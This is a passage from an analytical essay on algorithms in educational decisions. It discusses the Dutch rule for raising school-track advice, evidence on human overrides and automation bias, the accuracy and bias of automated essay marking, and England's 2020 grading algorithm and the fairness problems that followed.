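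There is a mathematical reason to take the charge seriously. Suppose the test's errors average out to zero. Before any refusals, the final advice is never lower than the test's and is sometimes higher, because a teacher's more optimistic advice stands. On average it must therefore be too high, however good the teachers are. If the errors of teacher and test are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and the same standard deviation σ, the higher of the two judgements is too high by σ/√π on average, or about 0.56σ. Under the rule, only schools' refusals can limit this effect, although the test's makers could also set stricter cut points.

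In practice, the overshoot has not reached the academic tracks. The share of pupils with a final advice for havo or above was 48.3% in the last year of the old rule and 48.6% two years into the new one. Most of the raised advices are lower down, among the vmbo levels, which fits with the strongest complaints coming from vmbo and practical schools. An overshoot is also not necessarily a mistake, because a good rule will err upwards if a capable child loses more by starting too low than a struggling one loses by starting too high.

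Kisteman, of the liberal party VVD, answered Soepboer in the debate by asking whether he had no objection to under-advising. He also cited an expert who doubted that final-year primary teachers are equipped to give good advice. The government has used a similar argument from the start. Rijksoverheid's *Gelijkere kansen voor leerlingen door doorstroomtoets* (2024) presented the first year's high rate of revision as a gain for girls and for children from poor or migrant families, whom schools had long underestimated. But a high rate shows only that schools followed the rule, not that the higher advice suited the pupils.

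In a fuller reply to parliament in August 2026, the state secretary responsible, Tielen (2026), said that the first pupils covered by the compulsory rule were only just reaching the third year of secondary school, when their track is usually settled. She expected slightly more of them to move down. Early research by the council of secondary schools had found that the share of pupils moving down after the first year had risen a little, but far less than the share whose advice was raised. She concluded that the measure seemed to be working well for the large majority of pupils. That conclusion is premature, since many children spend the first year in mixed classes, where the decision about moving down doesn't have to be made yet.

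Tielen also argued that the school's judgement still carries the most weight, because schools decline to raise the advice of about one eligible pupil in four. This shows that schools can refuse, but not whether they refuse in the right cases. She called it unwise to abolish the rule now, since thousands of pupils a year would then receive advice below the level they had shown on the test. She mentioned girls in particular, whom schools underestimate, according to a separate official study. The first part of an official evaluation was due in autumn 2026.

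Even good third-year figures will need careful interpretation, because schools still choose which pupils to refuse. Researchers could avoid this problem by comparing pupils who scored just above and just below a cut point on the test. These pupils have nearly the same ability, but the duty to raise the advice applies only to those above the cut point. If those pupils did better later, raising the advice would have been worthwhile, at least for pupils near the cut point.

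The dispute is also about whether the test should have this much authority. Schools may choose among six versions. The council of primary schools found the differences between them too large, while the tests' official supervisor called the results comparable. In July 2026 the Ministerie van OCW conceded in its *Kamerbrief overgang po-vo* (2026) that full comparability between several tests is unattainable. It also noted that schools seemed to get better results after switching from a digital to a paper test. The ministry plans to move to a single provider, in 2029–30 at the earliest, and is exploring whether all pupils should get broader advice.

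Others object to the idea that one track is higher than another. Floris Burgers, an educational anthropologist at Radboud University, told EenVandaag in *Doorstroomtoets kijkt vooral naar wat kind weet* that a pupil who is very good with her hands but also does well on paper will be advised to attend vwo, even if vmbo would suit her better. In principle, the rule lets a school refuse to raise its advice when a higher one is not in the pupil's interest. But a teacher who did this for a pupil talented at carpentry would have to explain in writing why the child should not aim "higher".

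### Overrides in hiring, courts and child protection

Researchers in other fields have measured more directly whether people override algorithms when they should. None of this work is about career guidance, but the problem is the same.

In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and managers could hire against its recommendation. Workers hired with the help of the test stayed about 15% longer. Among managers with similar applicants, those who more often hired a lower-rated person over a higher-rated one ended up with workers who left sooner. If the managers had mostly been acting on what they noticed in interviews, the workers they hired as exceptions should have stayed at least as long. Some managers may have cared about something other than how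 long people stayed, but a firm that bought the test to reduce turnover would have done better to allow fewer exceptions.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) asked the same question about American bail judges in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. An algorithm recommends whether to release a defendant before trial, based on the risk of misconduct, and a judge decides. As with students, nobody sees what a detained defendant would have done if released, so the researchers developed a method that accounts for these selective labels. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of those judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. These judges seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to react less to striking recent events.

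This result supports selective trust more than a general ban on overrides. A school might let only its best counsellors override, but it would struggle to identify them. If a counsellor overrides a formula 20 times in a year and is right 12 times, a 95% confidence interval for her true success rate runs from about 36% to 81%, so she could be excellent or wrong more often than right. The school also sees how each student did only in the course that student took, so even the count of 12 is partly a guess.

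Human decision-makers did better in two other studies. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined an American child-protection hotline where a technical fault had caused a risk tool to display some wrong scores. The call workers did not know about the fault, but they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, apparently because it didn't fit what they had learned about the family. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed a randomised trial in which a judge saw a risk assessment in only some cases. The assessment did not make the judge's bail decisions more accurate, but replacing the judge with an algorithm would have made them worse.

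People can catch gross errors, and not every algorithm beats the person it advises. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) helps reconcile these findings by pooling 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks, and combinations did better in tasks where people had to create something. Adding AI improved the result when people were better alone, but adding people made it worse when the AI was better alone.

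A likely explanation is that people need to be good at a task to know when to distrust someone else's answer to it. A counsellor who reviews predicted grades may therefore struggle to improve them, since formulas usually predict grades at least as well as people do. She has a better chance when the algorithm lacks important information that she can easily see, as with the call workers. The finding provides little evidence about questions such as whether a student would be happy as a nurse, because they have no agreed right answer for an experiment to score against.

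### When people follow the machine too readily

Human review can also fail in the opposite way, through automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 breast scans alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct only about 20% of the time, and the most experienced about 45%.

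Training doesn't necessarily prevent this. In a trial reported by Qazi, Ali and colleagues in 2025, doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI diagnosed written cases with optional advice from a chatbot. The researchers planted errors in some of the advice offered to half of the doctors. Those doctors scored about 14 percentage points lower than the others, although they were free to ignore the advice. A chatbot may be especially risky because it gives a fluent argument with its answer, while a formula gives only a number.

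The two kinds of failure call for opposite remedies, which makes oversight difficult to design. A college should make overriding harder if counsellors override too often, and accepting harder if they hardly check the recommendations. A college that doesn't know which problem it has could easily make it worse. To find out, it needs records of what counsellors thought before they saw the recommendation.

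### Whether a bad reviewer is better than none

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that requiring human review can do harm if the reviewers aren't very good. He examined 41 policies and concluded that "people are unable to perform the desired oversight functions" (quoted in Kandikatla and Radeljić). He also concluded that such policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable. A government can answer criticism of a tool by saying that a person always makes the final decision, and so never has to show that the tool works.

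This could happen in a college. Suppose it adopted a formula as weak as the ordinary English model at one of the New York colleges, and had an adviser sign off on each placement. It could then truthfully tell an unhappy student that a professional had reviewed her case, although the adviser would have had only 30 seconds to review a bad prediction and no particular reason to doubt it.

Green would shift the burden from the individual reviewer to the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that people can oversee it as proposed, and the public could examine the case. The Dutch system already does part of this. Parliament debates the default, the law defines when a school may refuse, and an annual monitor records the refusals. But the government made revision compulsory several years before anyone could know how the pupils would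 do.

I think Green is right about review as most institutions practise it. His evidence counts less against review designed with its known weaknesses in mind, and the Dutch rule has several features worth copying.

One is that the teacher commits to a preliminary advice before the test result exists, so she can't rely on it, and any disagreement is visible to everyone. A counsellor who opens a file with the algorithm's recommendation at the top never forms an independent view. The protection isn't perfect because, as Kolbe and van Onna warned, teachers who know that a high test result will bind them may adjust their preliminary advice in anticipation.

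This order also saves time, because only the 28% of pupils whose test result was higher need a second look. A counsellor with hundreds of students couldn't review every recommendation carefully, but she might manage the ones where a teacher's judgement and the formula differ.

The duty to give reasons discourages refusals based on habit or a vague feeling, and colleagues can check a written reason such as "her average fell while she was caring for her brothers." But writing one takes effort, so a busy teacher may let a wrong result stand. The Dutch rule deliberately favours accepting the result, because doing so raises the child's advice. If a college demanded reasons for departing from a formula that could also lower a student's placement, the same bias would hold some students back.

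Reviewers also need authority and feedback. Kandikatla and Radeljić argue that reviewers should be free to question the system's output rather than treat it as infallible. A junior adviser may find this difficult if her manager paid for the software. A teacher who refuses to raise a pupil's advice seldom learns whether the pupil later moved up. According to the Rotterdam research, telling teachers about their own biases can undo some of them. Sending each primary school the later results of pupils whose advice it refused to raise would be a cheap way to start.

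Students could take part in the review. Kandikatla and Radeljić cite work in medicine suggesting that doctors may engage more critically with an AI system's output when patients join in the reasoning. They consider the patient's contribution mainly psychological, but a student can contribute more, because she knows why her grades fell and whether the counsellor's reason for an override is true.

Under the Dutch rule, the test can raise the advice a child receives but never lower it. This protects children who panic in exams and limits the harm from a poor test. For course placement, where the New York trial's results also supported moving students up but not down, a college could let its formula admit students automatically and require a person to decide before anyone goes into a remedial course. The drawbacks are some failed courses and the upward drift described above, so the college would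 need to monitor how the admitted students do.

Career guidance has no such direction, because nursing isn't above or below accountancy. The nearest equivalent would be a rule that an algorithm may add occupations to the student's list but not remove any. A counsellor could follow the same rule. The student would still have to cross out occupations herself, and a long list can be a burden to someone who came for help narrowing it down. But removing a good option before she sees it will usually do her more harm than showing her a bad one she can reject.

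## How far automated assessment of students can be trusted

Whoever makes the final decision has to start from the student's marks. If an essay that deserved 15 out of 20 gets 11, a formula will predict a lower chance of passing, a counsellor will see a weaker writer, and the student may conclude that she isn't good enough to study history. The mistake is likely to go unnoticed, because her file contains the mark but not the essay.

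The harm from marking errors depends on how much weight the marks carry. In Bergman and colleagues' example maths formula, errors that took two points off a student's school average would lower her predicted chance of passing by about six percentage points, for example from 0.52 to 0.46. A college with a cut point of 0.50 would then place her in the remedial course.

Random errors in marks tend to cancel out. If each of 16 essay marks is typically off by a point in either direction, their average is typically off by only a quarter of a point. Errors that all go the same way don't cancel. If a student has eight teachers, some will mark too harshly and others too kindly, but if her school sends every essay to one program that underrates her style, all her marks will be too low. Career guidance draws on years of marks, so a small error that the program always makes can matter more than a large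 one that it makes once.

### Engines, chatbots and estimates

Automated assessment can mean three different things, one of which is essay scoring. To build an essay-scoring engine, developers collect a few thousand answers to a question, have people mark them, and train the engine to predict the marks. In older engines, designers chose the features, such as length, spelling and vocabulary. Newer engines use neural networks that learn their own features.

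A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can mark without that training. A teacher gives it the question, the mark scheme and the essay, and asks for a mark. The third method, statistical estimation, works out a probable grade without an exam answer, from information such as the student's earlier results and how past students at the same school did.

Williamson's *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for England's exams regulator, Ofqual, compares several types of marking system. The table bases its first two columns on that comparison and adds statistical estimation.

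| | Older essay-scoring engine | Language model given instructions | Statistical estimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks at the student's exam answer | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gives the same answer the same mark every time | Yes | Not necessarily | Doesn't apply |
| Experts can trace how it reached the result | Yes | No | Yes, if the formula is public |
| Where bias can come from | The human marks it learned from | The text it learned from | Past results and teachers' judgements |

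Engines built on neural networks are also consistent, but experts can't fully trace their marks.

Essay-scoring software can predict human marks well without measuring the quality of the writing. People often give high marks to long essays with rare words, so software trained on those marks may reward length and rare words. In 2014, Les Perelman, a former director of writing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and a group of students exploited this with a program that turned a few keywords into long, grammatical nonsense. Commercial scoring software gave the results high marks. Developers have since added filters for nonsense, but padding in a sensible essay is harder to detect.

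### Agreement with human markers

Developers usually test a marking system by comparing its marks with a person's. The simplest measure is exact agreement, the share of essays that get the same mark from both. But it treats a one-point gap and a five-point gap as equally bad, and it doesn't account for agreement that would occur by chance.

Quadratic weighted kappa (κ) deals with both problems. The formula is

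κ = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼ Oᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼ Eᵢⱼ), with wᵢⱼ = (i − j)²

Oᵢⱼ is the number of essays that got mark i from the person and mark j from the machine. Eᵢⱼ is the number expected if the machine's marks were randomly shuffled among the essays. Because the weight w is the square of the gap between the two marks, a two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point one. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

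Suppose a person and two engines each mark ten essays on a scale from 1 to 4.

| Essay | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Engine A | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Engine B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Each engine disagrees with the person on three essays, by one point each, so the numerator is 3 for both. The denominator is the disagreement expected from random pairing, which is 17 for engine A and 21 for engine B, whose marks are more spread out. Engine A's kappa is 1 − 3/17, or 0.82, and engine B's is 1 − 3/21, or 0.86.

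Suppose a college requires a score of 3 for its college-level course. Engine A misplaces one student (essay 5), while engine B misplaces three (essays 4, 5 and 6). Engine B misplaces more students despite its better kappa because all its errors fall at the cutoff. A college that uses automated marks for placement should therefore check how often the engine and a careful human marker would put a student on different sides of its own cutoff, since an average over the whole scale doesn't show this.

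Kappa can also be acceptably high when a machine is consistently harsh. If marks on a test have a standard deviation of 1.2 points, and a machine gives every student exactly one point less than a person would, kappa is 1 − 1/3.88, or 0.74. In 2012, ETS, the American organisation behind the GRE and TOEFL tests, published a framework that sets a minimum kappa of 0.70, which this machine would meet. The machine would still fail, because the framework also requires the average marks of person and machine to be nearly the same. A report that gives only the kappa leaves out this comparison of averages, which is the check that would reveal the harshness.

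### Human markers as the standard

All of this assumes that the person's mark is correct, and often it isn't. In 2018 Ofqual estimated that about 96% of maths students in England got the grade that a senior examiner's marking would have given them, compared with only a little over half of students in combined English language and literature. Most of the other students were one grade out.

An engine that reproduced ordinary English marking perfectly would reproduce those errors too. An engine can also be closer to the senior examiner than the average marker is, yet agree only moderately with the average marker. Williamson points out that a system may be meant to predict human marks, complement them, replicate them with their flaws, or improve on them, and that each aim needs different evidence. High agreement is good evidence of replication. To show improvement, researchers need a better standard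 than one marker's opinion, such as the consensus of several experienced examiners.

The e-Assessment Association's *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* argues for AI by pointing to human inconsistency. Markers get tired and their standards drift, which is why exam boards already use double marking and moderation. The association, whose members include technology providers, therefore asks whether AI can improve the existing process, not whether it is perfect. It cites a project in which AI agreed with moderated benchmark marks more than 91% of the time across tens of thousands of responses, and passed uncertain cases to people.

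The association is right to make the comparison with real human marking, but it doesn't name the project or its subject, or define agreement. A rate of 91% might be worse than a good human marker's if the responses were short science answers worth one mark each, while exact agreement of 91% would be astonishing for long history essays marked out of 25. Passing uncertain cases to people also works only if the system gives low confidence to the cases it gets wrong, and Williamson warns that the confidence measures of current AI don't necessarily reflect its accuracy.

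### Language models as markers

Language models are attractive because one system can mark many subjects without needing thousands of marked essays for each question. In an Oxford University Press survey covering South Africa, Brazil, the UK and Hong Kong, 56% of teachers used chatbots for marking, according to iAfrica's *Two in Three Learners Use AI Chatbots to Prepare for Exams* (2026). That figure doesn't distinguish between a teacher who asks for feedback on a practice paragraph and one who copies the chatbot's mark into a report.

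In *Can AI Grade Your Essays?* (2025), Seßler, Fürstenberg and colleagues compared how five language models and 37 teachers rated 20 essays by German pupils in years 7 and 8. They used ten criteria, such as the logic of the plot and the quality of expression. OpenAI's o1 did best. Its overall scores had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the teachers', so it put the essays in a broadly similar order. The models did better on language than on content, and they tended to give higher scores than the teachers.

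A rank correlation does not detect generous marking, since adding two points to every essay leaves the order unchanged. The estimate is also imprecise because it is based on only twenty essays. If 0.74 is treated as an ordinary correlation, its 95% confidence interval is about 0.44 to 0.89, which is consistent with either a poor marker or a very good one.

The researchers also measured how consistently each model scored the same essays when it marked them again. For o1, the figure was 0.80 on a scale where 1 means identical scores every time. This is usually interpreted to mean that about a fifth of the variation in its scores came from chance differences between runs. A school can reduce this variation cheaply by having the model mark each essay five times and averaging the scores. Averaging does not correct marks that are consistently too high, or a misreading that the model repeats each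 time.

Johnson and Zhang of ETS ran a much larger test in 2024. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, about 13,000 essays by American students in grades 8 to 12. It scored them about 0.9 points lower than human raters had on a six-point scale. For Asian American students the gap was about 1.1 points, and the researchers could not explain the difference. The other study had found that language models scored too high. The two studies used different models, instructions and essays, and a school can't assume that its own set-up will score too high or too low before testing it.

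A college could correct the model's general harshness by adding 0.9 to every score, but the extra 0.2 penalty for Asian American students would remain. Although small for any one student, this penalty would push some students near a cutoff below it, and it would recur in every essay the model marked.

Automated scoring can differ between groups of students even when their names are removed. In *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias in Essay Scoring?* (2025), Yang and colleagues used more than 25,000 student essays to test whether GPT-4o could infer the writers' demographics. It could often tell whether English was the writer's first language, and its scoring errors for non-native writers were larger when it had identified them correctly. This is a correlation, and essays that are easier to recognize as a non-native writer's may simply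 be harder to score. But it is a good reason to doubt that removing names makes automated marking blind.

These models are old by late 2026 standards, and newer ones may well mark better, so the results don't show how good AI marking can be. They do show what a school should check, since its supplier may replace the model mid-year, and a different model would then mark essays in May than in March.

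A further problem with coursework is that students can have a chatbot write it, which more careful marking cannot solve. The mark may then be accurate for a history essay but worthless as a guide to whether the student would enjoy or pass a history degree. Ofqual's chief regulator, Ian Bauckham, told MPs in January 2026 that he was increasingly worried about this. Heart's *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat* (2026) reports that extended writing makes up as much as 20% of some A-levels, including history and English. Most English applicants to university take these exams at 18. A recommendation system that treats coursework and supervised exams alike would steer some students towards subjects in which their marks reflect a chatbot's ability.

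### Texas and Massachusetts

American states have gone much further than England in letting software mark high-stakes tests. In spring 2024, Texas introduced an automated scoring engine for written answers across its state tests, known as STAAR. The state's education agency had trained it on about 3,000 answers, each marked twice by people, according to a Texas Tribune report that April. The engine scores every answer first, and people then rescore about a quarter of them. These include a random sample, answers the engine scores with low confidence, and answers it can't process, such as those full of slang or in another language.

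The agency expected to save $15 million to $20 million a year and to need fewer than 2,000 temporary markers, down from about 6,000. It stressed that the engine, unlike a chatbot, doesn't keep learning from the answers it scores. The state had already tried the engine in the December 2023 round, and when the number of zeros jumped, some district leaders blamed it. The agency denied that the engine was the cause. Districts could not settle the dispute by looking at averages, because many students in the December round are retaking a test they failed.

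The random sample is the most valuable part of the Texas design because it includes answers that the engine scored wrongly but with high confidence. Checking only the low-confidence answers would miss those errors. The sample gives a good estimate of how common errors are, but it is a poor way to find errors in a particular student's scores.

Students in Massachusetts write essays as part of a test called MCAS, and a contractor, Cognia, scores them with AI. Boston.com's *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025) reports that a temporary technical fault that year led to wrong scores for about 1,400 of 750,000 essays, in 145 districts. The state described this as one or two students per district on average, but its own totals work out to almost ten essays per district.

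In mid-July, when districts could still query their preliminary results, a teacher in Lowell discovered the fault because the scores didn't look right to her. Wendy Crocker-Roberge, an assistant superintendent there, reread three essays. Boston.com reports that one score was off by one point, another was off by two, and the third essay had received 0 out of 7 when she thought it deserved a 6. According to DESE's *Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System*, younger children's essays can earn up to four points for developing ideas and up to three for standard English. Cognia then rescored the affected essays, checked random batches of others, and finished in early August.

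An error rate of 1,400 in 750,000 is 0.19%, lower than that of many human marking operations. Errors this rare would also barely show in the usual statistics. If marks had a standard deviation of 1.6 points and all 1,400 essays were wrong by six points, kappa would fall by only about 0.01. In *An open letter about AI grading children's essays*, a critic of the system complains that people look at only 10% of students' work. If that 10% was a random sample, it should have contained about 140 faulty scores among 75,000 essays, few enough that they could easily pass for ordinary disagreement between markers.

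The Lowell teacher exposed the fault because she knew the children. This supports involving teachers, but only in a limited role. She didn't mark the whole test. She noticed that a few results made no sense and had some weeks to say so. A student whose teacher was on holiday, or who had just changed schools, would have had less chance of a correction.

ClassCloud, an education company, claims in its newsletter that Crocker-Roberge later reviewed nearly 1,000 essays. She reportedly found that the AI took off points without good reason, for example when children quoted the passage without quotation marks. If so, part of the problem was a mistaken standard rather than a temporary fault, and rescoring the 1,400 essays wouldn't have fixed it. ClassCloud also reports that machines alone scored about 90% of the essays on New Jersey's state tests before the state introduced a new adaptive format.

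### England's ban on AI as the only marker

In England, AI can't be the sole marker of students' work for regulated qualifications. Ofqual (2024) explains that it wrote to every exam board in September 2023 to say that this breaks its rules. Part of the reason is that an assessor has to be a person. Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners' work* quotes Ofqual's description of an assessor as "a person who undertakes marking or the review of marking."

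A definition is a weak reason by itself, since Ofqual could rewrite it. The regulator also says that AI marks may be biased, inaccurate and hard to explain. Its *Using AI in marking* (2026) concludes that AI is "nowhere near ready to take over high stakes marking", though it is promising for training markers and checking their work. Ofqual also argues that students have worked for years expecting trained people to mark their exams, and that a student who challenges a mark needs an explanation she can rely on.

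The ban does not cover software that marks by rules in which experts have fixed exactly which answers earn which marks, because Ofqual does not count it as AI. A computer may therefore mark a multiple-choice paper. Ofqual updated its policy in July 2026, but its approach has not changed as models have improved. BATOD's *Update to Ofqual's approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* quotes the regulator's statement that its approach "remains the same". That month Bauckham said that AI makes mistakes, invents things and reflects biases when it marks, according to Dyson (2026) in *More 'scrutiny' of coursework plans to protect exams from AI*.

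Teachers who mark coursework for these qualifications have slightly more freedom. JCQ's *AI Use in Assessments* (2025), guidance from the body that represents the largest exam boards, lets schools decide whether teachers may use AI to help with marking. Whatever the AI suggests, a person must still read all of the work and decide the mark, and that person remains responsible for it.

Will Van Reyk, director of innovation at St Paul's School in London, calls it preposterous to let teachers mark with AI chatbots, according to Head Topics' *Ofqual and JCQ Guidance Allows Teachers to Use AI Chatbots*. He objects that general chatbots have not been shown to mark fairly and that teachers have had no training in using them. JCQ and Ofqual reply that an expert must stay in charge.

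Following the rule strictly protects students well but saves teachers almost no time, because reading the work is most of the job. Teachers are therefore tempted to skim the essay and adopt the chatbot's mark. Dutch teachers decide on their preliminary advice before the test, but the guidance doesn't similarly require teachers to decide on a mark before seeing the AI's.

A chatbot may not decide a student's mark for an English literature essay, but this ban covers qualifications, not career guidance. A career tool could still read the same essay, score her "communication skills" and recommend a course based on that score, with no examiner involved.

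### The English grades of 2020

Ofqual's caution also comes from its experience in 2020. In March that year, the government cancelled A-levels and GCSEs, the exams students take at about 16, because of the pandemic. Universities had already made offers that depended on A-level grades, so students still needed grades for the exams they had not sat. The education secretary, Gavin Williamson, told Ofqual to keep the spread of grades similar to that of earlier years.

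For each subject, schools judged what grade each student would probably have achieved, known as the centre assessment grade, and ranked all the students from strongest to weakest, without ties. Ofqual expected teachers to be generous, and some schools to be more generous than others. Its model was a statistical formula, not a learned AI system, and for most classes it used the rankings and did not use the teachers' grades.

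The model first predicted what share of a school's students should get each grade. In simplified form:

P = C + r × (q − p)

C is the share of the school's students who got that grade in the subject over the previous three years. The term q is the share predicted for this year's students from their earlier exam results, p is the share the same method would have predicted for the previous students, and r is the fraction of students whose earlier results were available. If this year's students had stronger earlier results than the previous students, q was larger than p for the top grades, and the school got more of them.

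Take an invented class of 25 whose school had these results over three years.

| Grade | A* | A | B | C | D | E | U (fail) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past share | 0% | 12% | 28% | 36% | 16% | 4% | 4% |
| Students this year | 0 | 3 | 7 | 9 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Teachers' grades | 2 | 6 | 9 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If this year's class looks the same on paper as earlier classes, q equals p and the class gets the results in the second row. The model works down the ranking and gives an A to the first three students, a B to the next seven, and so on. The top student gets an A, although her teachers think she deserves an A*, because nobody at the school has had one recently. The bottom student, whose teachers expected a D, fails because about one student a year used to fail. If stronger earlier results had raised the predicted share of A*s from 4% to 8%, the school would have got one A*, and the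 second-ranked student would still have missed out.

#### Small classes

This method fails when few students take a subject. If four students took Latin in each of the past three years, twelve results are far too few to predict how this year's four would have done. Ofqual therefore used the teachers' grades unchanged for classes of about five or fewer. For classes of up to about 15, it combined the teachers' grades with the model's prediction, and for larger classes it used the model alone. It counted entries from earlier years as well as 2020 when measuring class size.

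The exception for small classes made statistical sense but had an unfair result. Teachers' grades were generous on average, so students in small classes kept a benefit that students in large ones lost. Ofqual had no rule that favoured private schools, but class size was linked to wealth, and small classes are more common in private schools. That summer, the share of grades at A or above rose by 4.7 percentage points in private schools, but by only 0.3 points in sixth-form and further education colleges, which teach many students in large groups.

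#### Results and withdrawal

Students got their A-level grades on 13 August. About 39% of the grades in England were lower than the teachers' grades, nearly 36% by one grade and most of the rest by two. Only about 2% were higher. Many of the reductions probably brought a generous grade back to what the student would have achieved. But nobody could tell which ones, and students who lost a university place had never had an exam to show what they could do.

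Ofqual could not test the whole process beforehand because schools had never submitted rankings. Instead, it tested the model on 2019 data, using rankings taken from that year's actual exam results, which were more accurate than any teacher could have produced in advance. The model still gave a large minority of students a different grade from the one they had achieved. One exam board, OCR, warned that the model was producing some rogue results, such as those for good students who came after a weak year group. Ofqual expected appeals to correct them.

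On 12 August, the day before the results, the education secretary promised that students could appeal using their mock exam marks. Ofqual published conditions for these appeals on 15 August and suspended them within hours. Two days later, after protests and threats of legal action, Ofqual and the government abandoned the model. Scotland had reversed a similar policy the week before. Students received their teachers' grades or the model's, whichever were higher, and the same rule applied to GCSEs on 20 August. Sally Collier, the head of Ofqual, resigned on 25 August.

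In the terms used earlier, the algorithm decided alone. Teachers supplied its rankings but couldn't override the result, even if they knew that year's best student was the best they had ever taught. Only ministers and the regulator could depart from the model, and only for all students at once.

#### A fair total and an unfair grade

The model did fairly well by the standard ministers had set. About 25% of A-level grades were A or A* in 2019, and the model's total for 2020 was only a couple of percentage points higher. The national figures would have seemed reasonable to a university comparing the country's school leavers with the previous year's.

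But the total for each grade can be right even when individual grades are wrong. If one student deserves an A and gets a B, and another deserves a B and gets an A, the number of each grade doesn't change. Those two errors would lower kappa but wouldn't affect the comparison with the national distribution. The model was also designed to match that distribution, so the match was no evidence that it had graded anyone correctly.

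Better accuracy wouldn't remove another objection. Even if a school's past results were the best available predictor of a student's grade, she could complain that her grade depended on how strangers had done in 2017, and that no effort of her own could have earned an A* if her school had none to give. An exam grade is supposed to be a record of what she did, whereas a prediction is based on what people like her usually do. A prediction can help a student judge her odds on a course she is considering, but it is unjust for an institution to issue it as her own achievement. That September, Roger Taylor, then Ofqual's chair, told MPs that the fundamental mistake was to believe the public would ever accept grades awarded this way.

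In the model's defence, exams also involve luck, and by Ofqual's own figures the chance of a correct grade in some English exams is little better than even. But a student who is unlucky in an exam can ask for a review of the answers she wrote, which students graded by the model in 2020 could not do because there were no exam answers to review.

#### What was wrong with the teachers' grades

The grades that replaced the model's were more popular, but they were also flawed. The share at A or A* rose by more than 12 percentage points in one year, to about 38%. Students are very unlikely to have improved that much. Teachers could not know which of their borderline students would have underperformed in the exams, and it was natural to give each the benefit of the doubt.

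Generous grading did harm mainly because some schools were more generous than others. Some had followed the guidance closely and compared their grades with past results, while others had been more optimistic, and nothing corrected the difference once the model was withdrawn. Teachers' predictions can also be unfair to some students. In 2016, Gill Wyness, an economist at University College London, found that among applicants who went on to achieve high grades, those from poorer homes were more likely to have been predicted grades that were too low.

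The reversal gave about 15,000 students the grades for a first-choice university that had already rejected them. Popular universities had already filled many of those places, and Durham offered money to students who would wait a year. Students who distrusted both the model and their teachers could sit an exam in the autumn. This was the only way to get a grade for work they had actually done, but most university courses had started by then.

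## Whether predictions from past students treat new students fairly

England's 2020 grading model based students' grades partly on how earlier students at their school had done. Placement formulas and AI advisers also rely on data about past students, and if those students had unequal chances, the predictions can repeat that inequality without anyone intending it. Teachers and counsellors judge new students by earlier ones too, and their predictions can be just as unfair.

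### How unfairness gets into the data

Some records reflect the advice students received rather than their abilities. Suppose counsellors at a school used to steer boys with good maths marks towards engineering and girls with the same marks towards nursing. A model that recommends whatever similar students went on to study will repeat that pattern. Leaving sex out of the data may not help much, because a student's other subjects and activities often reveal it. The school could have the model predict success instead, but few of those girls ever tried engineering, so there would be little data on how well they do in it. This is known as the selective labels problem.

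Grades measure opportunity as well as ability. In the Netherlands, Vreeken and colleagues report that 25% of pupils with low socio-economic status get a final advice for havo or above, compared with 80% of those with high status. Pupils with roots outside Europe get such advice less often than pupils of Dutch origin, but most of that gap disappears among pupils of the same status.

The advice is also a less reliable forecast for disadvantaged pupils. Three years later, 12% of low-status pupils were above the level they had been advised to take, compared with 7% of high-status pupils. But 21% of low-status pupils were below it or had repeated a year, compared with 9% of high-status pupils. Raising the advised level for everyone would mean that fewer pupils end up above it, but more end up below it or repeat a year.

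A third problem is that some groups are small. If 9 of the 15 past students who came from adult education passed a course, their pass rate was 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 80%. With 900 out of 1,500, it would run from about 57% to 62%. Small school districts can have this problem with all their students. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) notes that they may have to borrow data from other districts to train a model, and the patterns in that data may not hold for their own students.

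### Two standards of fairness that conflict

Even with plentiful and accurate data, a college may be unable to meet two reasonable demands at once. A score should mean the same thing for every group, so that 40% of students with a score of 0.40 pass in each group. Students who would pass should also face the same risk of being wrongly held back, whatever their group.

Suppose a college gives every applicant a score of either 0.80 or 0.40 and admits those above 0.50. The scores are perfectly calibrated in both group A and group B, but group B has had worse schooling and more of its students have the low score.

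| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Score of 0.80, admitted | 75 | 25 |
| Score of 0.40, held back | 25 | 75 |
| Would pass the course | 70 | 50 |
| Would pass, but held back | 10 | 30 |
| Share of capable students held back | 14% | 60% |

A capable student in group B is about four times as likely to lose her place. The last row follows from a simple formula:

share of capable students held back = (share of the group held back × pass rate among them) / pass rate of the whole group

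For group A this is 0.25 × 0.40 / 0.70, and for group B it is 0.75 × 0.40 / 0.50. Calibration makes the 0.40 the same for both groups, but group B's result is higher because more of its students are below the cut point and its overall pass rate is lower.

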